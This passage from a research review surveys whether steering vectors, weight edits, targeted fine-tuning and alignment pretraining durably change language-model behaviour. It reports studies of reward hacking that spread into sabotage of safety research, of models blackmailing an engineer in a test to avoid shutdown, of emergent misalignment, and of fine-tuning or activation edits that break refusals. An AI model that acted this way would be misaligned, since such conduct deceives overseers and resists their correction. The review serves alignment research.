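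Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average, LoRA fine-tuning 0.62 and a mean-difference vector 0.24, even with the best strength chosen for each concept. Under every steering method, instruction-following got worse as the strength increased. The concepts came from automatic labels for the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many separate features. Wu and colleagues note that these labels often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. They also found that the autoencoders' features steered worse than mean-difference vectors, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this ranking.

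*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them. Steering still lowered the average coherence score to 49, compared with about 88 for prompting. Panickssery and colleagues limited steering strength because both human readers and GPT-4, their judge model, found that the text got worse at higher strengths.

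Common benchmarks can miss the early stages of incoherence caused by steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that answers from Qwen2.5 7B became incoherent sooner when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one, and that neither perplexity nor a test of instruction following fully captured this difference. Accuracy tends to fall along with coherence. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), the least coherent steered answers were correct 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent were correct 70% to 90% of the time. Hard questions could lower both scores, so the correlation doesn't prove that incoherence causes the errors.

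### A more selective vector

Some of the damage comes from what else the vector contains. If the examples of a behavior also happen to be longer or mostly about cooking, the average difference includes length or cooking too, and steering adds those to every answer. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, filter these out by comparing the target with several other concepts. They subtract a common average from all activations, compute S, the average of hhᵀ, for each concept, and form

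A = S_target − r · mean(S_other)

where r sets how strongly to penalize variation that other concepts share. The leading eigenvectors of A are directions along which the target varies much more than the others do. The method projects the target's mean difference onto these directions and steers with the result. CIR and RepSelect rely on the same idea when they keep an unlearning update away from shared directions.

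Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by building vectors from examples, about 90% of which concerned a single topic. The unfiltered vector had a cosine similarity of 85% to the topic's direction, and its AxBench score fell from 0.57 to 0.31. The filtered vector had a similarity of 7% and kept 88% of its score. In their main tests on Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the AxBench score from 0.48 for CAA to 0.84, but prompting scored 1.03. On expressing emotions, the filtered vector scored 89 out of 100 and prompting scored 77.

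The filtered vector also kept a joint score of 80% for fluency and expression of the concept over 20 turns of conversation, while other steering methods drifted. This is some evidence that selectivity can improve durability, at least within a conversation.

Whether steering outlasts a prompt depends on the prompt. In *DIAL* (2026), a single request for a concept in the user's first message had almost no effect by the tenth turn, when the concept score was 0.20, compared with 0.16 for no intervention. The paper's trained steering method, which acted on every token, still scored 0.69, down from 1.13 at the second turn. But in the 20-turn test, a system prompt, which gives instructions for the whole conversation, scored about the same as the filtered vector by the end.

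### Reusing a vector after training

Steering vectors often still work after training that changes a model a great deal. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B also steered its chat version, especially in layers 10 to 15. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, flattering, rude and humorous personas from checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B published throughout its training. Vectors extracted after as little as 0.22% of pretraining could steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 30% to those from the end of pretraining.

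They scaled each vector to the typical size of the activations in the model they were steering:

h + cμv/‖v‖

where μ is that typical size and c is the strength. This matters when someone reuses a vector, because training can change the size of activations as well as their direction. A fixed α could then become too weak, or strong enough to spoil the text, even if the direction remained right.

Vectors can also lose part of their benefit when they are moved between versions of a model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and moved them between base, chat and math versions of the same models. In most cases the vectors kept some of their effect, typically 30% to 70% of the gain from vectors trained for the receiving model. None of these experiments fine-tuned a finished chat model for a new job and then tested the old vector, but chat training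 usually changes a model more than that kind of fine-tuning does. If a vector does fail, it can be replaced quickly, since Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one GPU to make one.

### Writing the steering into the weights

A developer who releases an open model can't make its users add a steering vector. Glass, Tucker and colleagues therefore tested steering that is built into the weights in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026). A weight matrix can't add the same vector every time, as CAA does, because its output depends on its input. But a developer can change the matrix to amplify or weaken the part of its output along a chosen direction. Glass and colleagues used this method to make five models with 3 to 14 billion weights answer more briefly, then fine-tuned all the models' weights.

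Answers to requests for a brief summary averaged 108 tokens before the edit and 61 after it. The edited models averaged 69 tokens after training on example answers and 59 after reinforcement learning. After the training on examples, three Llama models kept the full effect, while SOLAR 10.7B lost it completely. Reinforcement learning shortened unedited models' answers only to 96 tokens, so the edit accounts for most of the reduction to 59. The paper doesn't report how training on examples affected unedited models, and that training may itself have shortened some answers.

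A second edit suppressed refusals. Training on example answers undid 69% of its effect on average, although only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. Reinforcement learning undid 2%. The two kinds of training used different data, so this doesn't show that one inherently preserves the edit better than the other.

Across all 20 runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit's weight change, even where the old behavior had largely returned. Changes elsewhere in the model must have compensated for the edit. Experiments on edited facts and on refusals support this explanation, since freezing the relevant weights did not reliably preserve the behavior. A developer therefore can't confirm that an edit still works by checking that it is still in the weights.

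### Steering against a permanent edit

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, an October 2026 study, compared CAA with an edit built from similar contrasts. The edit uses 25 questions, each with one instruction to answer badly and another to answer well. For every weight Wᵢⱼ it computes

sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| (r·Fⱼ − Tⱼ)/(1 + r)

where Fⱼ and Tⱼ measure how active the weight's input is under the bad and the good instruction. With r = 0.37, the score is positive only if the input is at least 2.7 times as active under the bad one. The method then weakens, deletes or reverses the top 4% of weights in each matrix.

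With perplexity held to a fixed limit, Llama-3.1-8B gave non-sexist answers 82.5% of the time after the edit and 12.5% with steering, but these figures come from the data used to choose the settings. On separate test questions, the model gave sexist answers 33% of the time after the edit, 76% with steering and 84% with neither. Averaged over five models, the edit lowered the rate of sexist answers from 58% to 24%, a system prompt asking for fairness lowered it to 30%, and the two together lowered it to 12%.

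The researchers also built edits and vectors to make models answer honestly when told to lie, and tested them on prompt formats other than the one used to build them. The table shows the percentage of honest answers. The multi-turn averages also include interventions built from multi-turn prompts.

| Model | Single-turn, edit | Single-turn, steering | Single-turn, neither | Multi-turn, edit | Multi-turn, steering | Multi-turn, neither |
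|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 63.5 | 33.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9 | 93.7 | 70.3 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 60.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 94.6 | 90.5 | 72.9 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 68.0 |
| Falcon3-3B | 93.6 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Average | 95.8 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 73.6 | 69.5 | 52.1 |

Llama accounts for much of the edit's lead. Without Llama, the single-turn gap shrinks from 12 points to 5, and steering does slightly better in multi-turn conversations. On Phi and Falcon, the edited models were less honest over several turns than the unedited ones.

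The comparison doesn't show that weights are a better place to intervene than activations, because the edit changed many layers and steering changed only one. The edit also wasn't especially precise. It had a much larger footprint, and it made four models 8 to 29 points less willing to write false statements for legitimate purposes such as fiction. Its durability under later training is untested, because the study assumes that nobody changes the weights afterward.

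### Localized and ordinary training of an agent

In another October 2026 study, *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe held the training data fixed and varied only how much of the model could change. They gave each model a one-line task, such as sending the draft addressed to Sam, and a workspace of three items. The model had to act or ask one question. Four of the five models asked for clarification on 84% to 90% of requests that had only one possible meaning. The fifth, Phi-4, did so on 36%.

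The team first trained probes to predict a model's decision from its activations just before the answer. Strongly pushing the activations along the probe's direction at one layer turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions. In four of the models, a weaker push that only matched the average activation of cases where the model acted worked 12% to 20% of the time.

Steering on every request would also suppress useful questions, so the team added a gate that applied steering only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and another that the model was about to ask anyway. On Qwen2.5-3B, this cut failures from 86–95 per 200 requests to 16–24 and removed only 2–4 of about 93 legitimate questions. Telling the model in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made the problem worse. On Gemma 2 2B, a direction for the general style of asking worked better than the one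 for this decision, so the narrow scope came more from the gate than from the vector.

To make the change permanent, Zavattari and colleagues trained two LoRA adapters on the same corrections, one limited to the layers around the decision and one covering every layer. They fixed six criteria in advance. Four applied to each adapter:

- A simulated overseer had to intervene at most half as often.
- The overseer's total burden, which counts watching as well as intervening, had to fall by at least 50%.
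- The model could lose at most 10 of about 100 legitimate questions (the retention criterion).
- Its score on a 50-item ability test could fall by at most 5 points.

Under the fifth criterion, localization counted as beneficial if a run passed the first four with at most a third as many trained parameters and either no greater burden or smaller side effects. The sixth only required reporting the burden next to that of gated steering. None of the criteria involved further training, so the study measures precision but not durability. The table counts the runs that passed the first four.

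| Model | Localized | All layers | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | All-layer training lost 11 to 14 legitimate questions |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | The localized model never asked anything |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Localized training lost 12 to 15 legitimate questions |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Localized training lost 51 to 92 legitimate questions |
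| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Localized training twice missed the burden target |

On Qwen, localization preserved the useful questions while training 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It also avoided a fault introduced by all-layer training, which made the model repeat a question the user had already answered. On most other models, localization made the change less precise in scope. On Gemma, for example, an adapter with three trainable layers couldn't learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers it learned never to ask questions, and it needed 18 of the 26 layers to learn to ask when a request was unclear. Drake and Eberstadt's low-rank adapters may have failed in a similar way, since a cruder, broader habit can be the easiest to learn when an adapter has too little capacity for a conditional one.

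Zavattari and colleagues devised two rules for predicting which models would benefit from localization. One used the overlap between the decision direction and the style direction, and the other used the depth of the decision layer. Both rules failed on models they had not been fitted to, so for now a developer has to train versions with and without localization and compare them.

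## Training a general character instead of a single behavior

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. Drake and Eberstadt later studied this effect, called emergent misalignment, in Qwen models. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned more about the kind of assistant that would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user than about code itself.

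If a few thousand examples can make a model's character worse, a developer might be able to improve it with other examples that teach general values, instead of correcting one behavior at a time. One reason to try this is the conjecture that broad changes last longer than narrow ones.

### Narrow and general solutions

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared a narrow and a broad change learned from the same data. Fine-tuning a chat model on bad medical advice normally makes it misaligned on many subjects. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they minimized

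L = L_medical + λD_other

where L_medical is the usual training loss on the bad advice, D_other measures how far the model's predictions on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

The penalty produced a narrow solution, but this solution was less efficient than the general one, because a weight change of a given size reduced the training loss by less. It was also less stable, because adding random noise to the weight change raised the loss faster. When training continued without the penalty, the narrow model drifted toward general misalignment.

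This supports the conjecture more directly than most comparisons do, because the two solutions differ in scope but share a model and a dataset. But the later training used the same bad advice, which favors the general solution, so the experiment doesn't show that the narrow solution would fade faster during training on unrelated harmless data. Resistance to random noise is also a poor guide to durability in general. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred benign examples were enough to restore good behavior in a model with emergent misalignment, so a broad change can be both easy to learn and easy to reverse.

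In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without using a penalty. They trained one model on one harmful domain with 29 learning-rate schedules, hoping that some would lead to a different solution. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data equally well and was better aligned outside that domain.

Stopping training early may work better. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping between those two points avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. This is compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues, because a model usually fits its training data less closely when training stops early.

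Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in those with more than 200 billion weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work that found it across model families and sizes, even with rank-1 adapters. Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer test prompts substantially changed the measured rate, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the rate also changes when a different judge scores the same answers.

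*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model with an honesty vector extracted before this training lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%, depending on the steering method, so the vector still worked on the retrained model.

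### Safety training that stays narrow

Good behavior does not always generalize as easily as bad behavior. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks, earning high scores without solving the problems. Learning to cheat led to other misconduct, including attempts to sabotage safety research. After standard safety training with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in *agentic* tasks, where it used tools and acted by itself. Safety training with more varied prompts worked better.

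Anthropic had a similar problem with its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examine why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They mainly blame a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat without tools. To fill the gap, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

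| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The model resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss ethics and values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger version of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked least like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to respond. It still matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, and it did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior. Quality mattered as well as variety. The rate was 19% when the team omitted the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document that sets out its intended values.

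Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations resembling the tests, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such temptations. A precise fix can therefore remove the behavior that developers measure without fixing the wider problem.

Training on documents gave a broader improvement. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, during which alignment continued to rise.

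Training on documents can also determine what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values if the earlier documents had described different specifications.

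Reinforcement learning can also make good behavior generalize. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of tests, including in domains they had not trained on. They report that these gains also persist under adversarial pressure.

### Alignment pretraining

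All of these methods start with a model already trained on most of the internet, including much fiction about dangerous machines. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed what the training text said about AI from the beginning. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text, a stage called *midtraining*. For some models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI acts well in the documents used for some of these models and badly in those used for others.

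In the tests, the model chose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Before any chat training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned one 45% of the time. Training on documents about badly behaved AIs raised this to 51%, and training on documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered it only to 31%. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, with about 2,800 for each. But the documents about well-behaved AIs also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions from a textbook for which the team had written no documents.

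All the models then received the same several billion tokens of fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AIs still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model (9% of the time, against 34%).

The model pretrained on documents about misbehaving AIs also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes that behavior easier for later training to target. But in other runs, they added the misaligned documents only near the end of pretraining, and the increase in misalignment lasted. The same kind of document can therefore have opposite effects depending on when it appears in pretraining.

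OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The team trained the model on 340 million tokens of documents, then gave it reasoning training but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those Tice and colleagues used, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In most chat tests, the aligned and misaligned documents had similar effects, and both left the model at least as well aligned as one trained on neither. In agentic tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

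This makes it less likely that models simply imitate the AIs they read about. Reading about an AI making any ethical choice may make the issue more salient, which could help later training regardless of what the AI chooses. The same evidence also makes the drop from 34% to 9% look less general, since multiple-choice questions resemble the documents more closely than real tasks do. The documents in Anthropic's experiments did improve agentic behavior, but those experiments used different texts and a company's full training process, so they don't show which difference mattered.

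### A persona from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) went further by training the model to write as the desired assistant throughout pretraining. The team started with its own constitution and had another model write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents, including all those that a classifier flagged as harmful. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and added only about 0.55% to the training text. Fine-tuning then taught the model to answer users as the same persona, a step the team calls *persona binding*.

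The experiment isolates the effect of timing by giving one model the reflections throughout pretraining and another the same reflections only at the end. Both models had 3 billion weights, were trained on 500 billion tokens and received the same fine-tuning. In a test of moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one. The late model did no better than one that had never seen the reflections. In a smaller pair, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the early model's advantage was only about 4 points.

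Timing mattered much less for refusals. The late model resisted attempts to make it comply with harmful requests at least as well as the early one did.

The team then tested whether the results would last:

| Disturbance | Values | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples | Weakened in every model, but the early models kept their lead | Harmful compliance rose from about 2% to 20–60%, with no clear benefit from early training |
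| The same, with 3,000 safety examples mixed in | Mostly restored | Harmful compliance back to about 2% |
| Suppressing the activations behind refusals | Weakened, but the early models kept their lead | Broken in every model |
| Changing the format of the conversation | Barely changed | Broken in every model |

Every model became less aligned after the chemistry training, so keeping a lead is a weaker result than keeping the original behavior. The team also had to change how it scored the models because they could no longer answer with a single letter. Most tests of values compare the probabilities of given options, so they do not show how the models would act when writing freely. Still, the same training and disturbance affected values and refusals differently, which fits the evidence that refusals depend on a shallow mechanism.

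The gains also depended on persona binding. When the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary answers instead of answers in the persona's voice, most of the benefit in moral dilemmas disappeared. A model may therefore retain values from pretraining that don't govern how its assistant behaves.

### A value that faded

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report the clearest case of a training effect failing to persist. They chose concern for animals because ordinary safety training rarely covers it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. They trained one copy of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on compassionate answers to users' questions. They then trained both copies on instructions unrelated to animals. The table shows percentage scores on 26 questions about animal welfare.

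| Unrelated examples afterward | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents' lead shrank from 36 points to 6, and then was no longer statistically significant. The paper lists survival of later fine-tuning among its contributions, but this experiment supports that only for the first 2,500 examples. The final narrowing happened partly because the second model improved. General instruction training also raised the scores of a model with no compassion training, so the test partly measures skill at answering questions. It is therefore hard to know how much compassion remained in either model at the end.

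The first row also doesn't show that documents teach values better than conversations do, because the documents provided 5.12 million tokens of training on compassion and the answers provided only 0.19 million.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they trained a finished chat model, whereas Tice and colleagues taught values before chat training. This may be part of the explanation, but when Nutter and colleagues put animal-welfare documents before chat training, the behavior still ended up much weaker than when the documents came last. Teaching values early helped them last in some experiments but did not guarantee it.

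### Timing, quantity or diversity

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied timing with ordinary skills instead of values. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on web text, and for some models they included part of a music dataset. They then trained all the models on the music data and fine-tuned them on chemistry. After the music training, all the models predicted music about equally well. The benefit of early exposure appeared only after the chemistry training, when the models with early exposure had lost less of their ability to predict music.

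In a second experiment, every model saw each music text exactly once, so only the timing varied. Moving more of the music texts into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry training but better afterward. Feng and colleagues conclude that a developer should split the data between pretraining and later training, since later training has a stronger immediate effect and early exposure makes that effect last.

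They explain the result with a simple linear network that learns three tasks in turn, one for each stage. Some of its features respond to all three kinds of data, while others respond only to music. Gradient descent learns the strongest features first and leaves the weakest near zero. If a music feature has strength β and music makes up a share α of the pretraining data, the feature's strength during pretraining is αβ. Suppose β is 10 and the network learns only features stronger than 0.2. Without music in the pretraining data, the feature's strength is zero and the network never learns it, but 3% music raises the strength to 0.3, so the network does.

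In this network, a feature that starts at zero stays at zero, so a model without early exposure can learn music only by altering features that other tasks also use. Chemistry training then changes those features again. A model with early exposure can put part of its musical skill in features that chemistry never activates, so chemistry training gives them no gradient. *Distance Is Not Enough* makes a very similar argument about unlearning, which lasts if it changes weights whose inputs are inactive during later training.

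This account supports the rival idea that selectivity makes changes durable. Pretraining is about as diffuse as training can be, but here it protects a skill by creating features specific to it. The explanation fits music better than values, though. A value such as honesty should affect every kind of conversation, so later training will probably activate whatever features it depends on.

The best time to introduce safety data during pretraining can depend on how the model later generates text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They added refusals and rewritten versions of harmful texts from the start, after 20% of the training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the model that started after 20% was the safest after fine-tuning on math. The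 model that started from the beginning had seen more safety data, so the team argues that quantity alone cannot explain the result. They suspect that a model needs some general understanding before safety data can teach it more than shallow rules. But starting from the beginning worked best with a generation method that discards continuations the model predicts to be harmful.

Tice and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from starting early. After chat training, the model trained on aligned documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. A model that saw them only in the last 1% of its training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, did so 15.2% of the time. Minder and colleagues found a large difference between early and late reflections, but they tested on dilemmas less like the training data. Late training may be enough for situations similar to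 its examples, while early training may be needed for values to generalize to unfamiliar ones. No experiment has compared both kinds of data on both kinds of test.

The diversity of the training data clearly affects how widely a behavior spreads. Kutasov and colleagues reduced agentic misconduct by adding tool descriptions to their chat-based safety training, even though the model had no use for the tools. In smaller models, Minder and colleagues got weaker results when they attached reflections only to harmful documents or only to harmless ones. The effect of diversity on durability is less clear. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents were more repetitive than their questions and answers but initially taught the value better, perhaps because the documents contained much more text. None of these studies varied diversity alone and then measured how much of the behavior survived unrelated training.

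### What it costs to build values in

Building values in from the start is expensive. Each model that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and Minder and colleagues needed reflections for 51 million documents. A company that is already pretraining a model pays only for the extra text, but it can't apply the method to a finished model. The method can also reduce a model's abilities somewhat. Aligned documents lowered the average score on seven standard tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%, though Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so some of the drop could be due to chance.

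Durable values are also harder to revise. Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of their constitution. Averaged over five articles, the model trained with early reflections still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning. This shows that the model had learned the articles during pretraining, so a developer who later decides an article is a mistake can't remove it simply by leaving it out of fine-tuning. Teaching the values near the end of pretraining is a possible compromise, because developers can repeat that stage without starting again.

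Control over scope is also poor. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal documents never mentioned people, but they made models more compassionate toward humans than matched documents about urban density did, and this difference persisted after instruction training. That side effect is welcome, but Nutter and colleagues found an unwelcome one, reality drift, after training on similar documents. A character can also fail to apply where it should. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, so some of its good behavior depended on the name.

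A good character acquired early does not protect a model from every later change. Tice and colleagues found that alignment pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment when they later trained their models on narrowly harmful data.

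## Whether precise changes must be fragile

Some precise changes wear off quickly and others last, but experiments alone can't show whether the fragile ones were bound to fail or were just made with a poor method. A theorem could, but to prove that precise changes must be fragile, it would have to start from a change that is precise in footprint, scope or selectivity and derive that some stated disturbance removes it. Five published results are similar enough to be mistaken for such a proof, but most of them establish limits on something other than durability.

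### Curvature and the fourth-power law

Refusals seem to depend on a small number of directions in a model's weights, which makes their fragility puzzling. On average, a random direction in n-dimensional space has only d/n of its squared length in any chosen set of d directions. With a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that share is one in a million, so training on math problems should barely change the weights along those directions.

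Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that it misses them only at first. They measure alignment by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers. If the model starts at its best on this measure, a small weight change Δ lowers it by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information for those answers. Their theorem applies when three things hold, which they call the *Alignment Instability Condition*:

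- F has d large eigenvalues, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
- The gradient g of the new task starts almost perpendicular to those d directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, where P projects onto them.
- The gradient turns toward the sensitive directions as the weights move, so ‖F^½P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ, where the matrix ∇g describes how g changes from place to place.

After training in very small steps for a time t, the weights have moved by

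−tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + smaller terms

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second has a substantial one. Drift in those directions grows as t², and the damage grows as the square of the drift, which gives a loss of about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training therefore multiplies the damage by sixteen.

A made-up model with two weights, f and s, illustrates the mechanism. The alignment loss is ½ks², which depends only on s, and the new task's loss is −f + cfs. Starting from f = s = 0, training on the new task at first changes only f. As f grows, training also changes s, unless c is zero. After training for a short time t, f is about t and s is about −ct²/2, so the alignment loss is about kc²t⁴/8. With k = c = 1, that is 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 and 0.0002 at t = 0.2.

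The general proof has a gap that this example avoids. Springer and colleagues bound the loss from below by the t⁴ term minus an error of order t³. Early in training, t³ is much larger than t⁴ (100 times larger at t = 0.01), so the bound can fall below zero, where it is uninformative. They could remove the cubic error by assuming that the first step has no effect on the ideal answers, but another effect of order t⁴ would remain and could offset the coupling. Their appendix also lets the sensitive directions rotate during training, which subtracts a term of order t² from the drift. The drift is also of order t², so the result then holds only if the coupling outweighs the rotation.

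The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the model starts optimal, meaning that its answers match the ideal ones exactly and any change can only make them worse. Real safety training leaves room for improvement. In the two-weight example, suppose the alignment loss also contains a linear term, bs. Drift then adds −bct²/2 to the loss, which outweighs the t⁴ term early on and can be an improvement. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption, that every small change Δ raises the loss by at least ½ΔᵀFΔ − C‖Δ‖³ for some constant C. But if moving in some direction reduced the loss, a small enough step that way would violate this inequality, so the model must still start at a local optimum.

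The theorem also depends on sharp curvature, but Guo, Chen and colleagues found that extra refusal training reduced sharpness about 100-fold in most layers. This weakens the picture of alignment as a sharp ridge, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't require alignment training to sharpen anything. If every sensitive direction became 100 times flatter and nothing else changed, the same training would do a hundredth of the damage. But because damage grows with the fourth power of the amount of training, only about 3.2 times as much training would do the original damage.

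The experiments test other parts of the account. To check whether sensitivity is concentrated, the team estimated F for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers. If each answer supplied one gradient, this estimate could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the sample size guaranteed some of the concentration they found.

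They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed ΔᵀFΔ for the resulting weight changes. With full fine-tuning, this score was usually higher for the datasets that made the models more harmful, but with LoRA there was no clear relation. The score measures how far the weights ended up moving along sensitive directions. It can't show whether the path started perpendicular to those directions and then bent toward them, and they did not measure γ or track the loss over time.

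They conclude that some degradation is unavoidable, but their results include exceptions. Full fine-tuning on 100 math problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Llama's from 1.11 to 1.38. LoRA training on the same problems left Llama's score almost unchanged, at 1.10.

If the proof were complete, it would show that a good separation at the start of later training is not enough, which matters for defenses that compute a set of protected directions once and then keep updates out of them. Even a complete proof would not show that selective changes fade. The coupling is zero, so the theorem doesn't apply, if later data never activates the inputs to the changed weights even as earlier layers change, as in the idle-input argument for unlearning.

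### Elasticity

An older argument is that fragility depends on the amount of data behind a behavior. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that models are *elastic*, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining.

Their theory treats a language model as a compression program. A good predictor can store text in little space, because a token to which it gives probability p takes −log₂p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Training on several datasets then amounts to finding one code for all of them. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible texts, assume that a finite model can learn only the top levels, and average the trees in proportion to the datasets' sizes:

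p = Σᵢ pᵢ|Dᵢ| / Σᵢ|Dᵢ|

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. The theorem states that, as D₃ grows, the model's fit to D₂ changes about k times as fast as its fit to D₁, where k = |D₁|/|D₂|. With a trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 million of alignment, k is 10,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs in series, where the same force stretches a weak spring much more than a stiff one. (Their definition and their text disagree about whether a higher compression score means a better or a worse fit, so the direction of the change is less clear than its size.)

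The largest simplification is that the model compresses all the data together. Developers train in stages, and the formula leaves out their order. Feng and colleagues' music experiment showed that order matters even when the amount of data stays fixed. The formula also leaves out what the new data contains, apart from assuming that its probabilities follow a Pareto distribution. It therefore can't explain why some harmless datasets damage refusals much more than others of the same size.

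In one of the paper's two kinds of experiment, the team fine-tuned base models in three stages and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, sometimes clearly (0.227 against 0.323) and sometimes barely (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the two directions used different target texts. Earlier checkpoints may write more predictable answers, which would lower the loss even if the models had no tendency to return to their earlier behavior.

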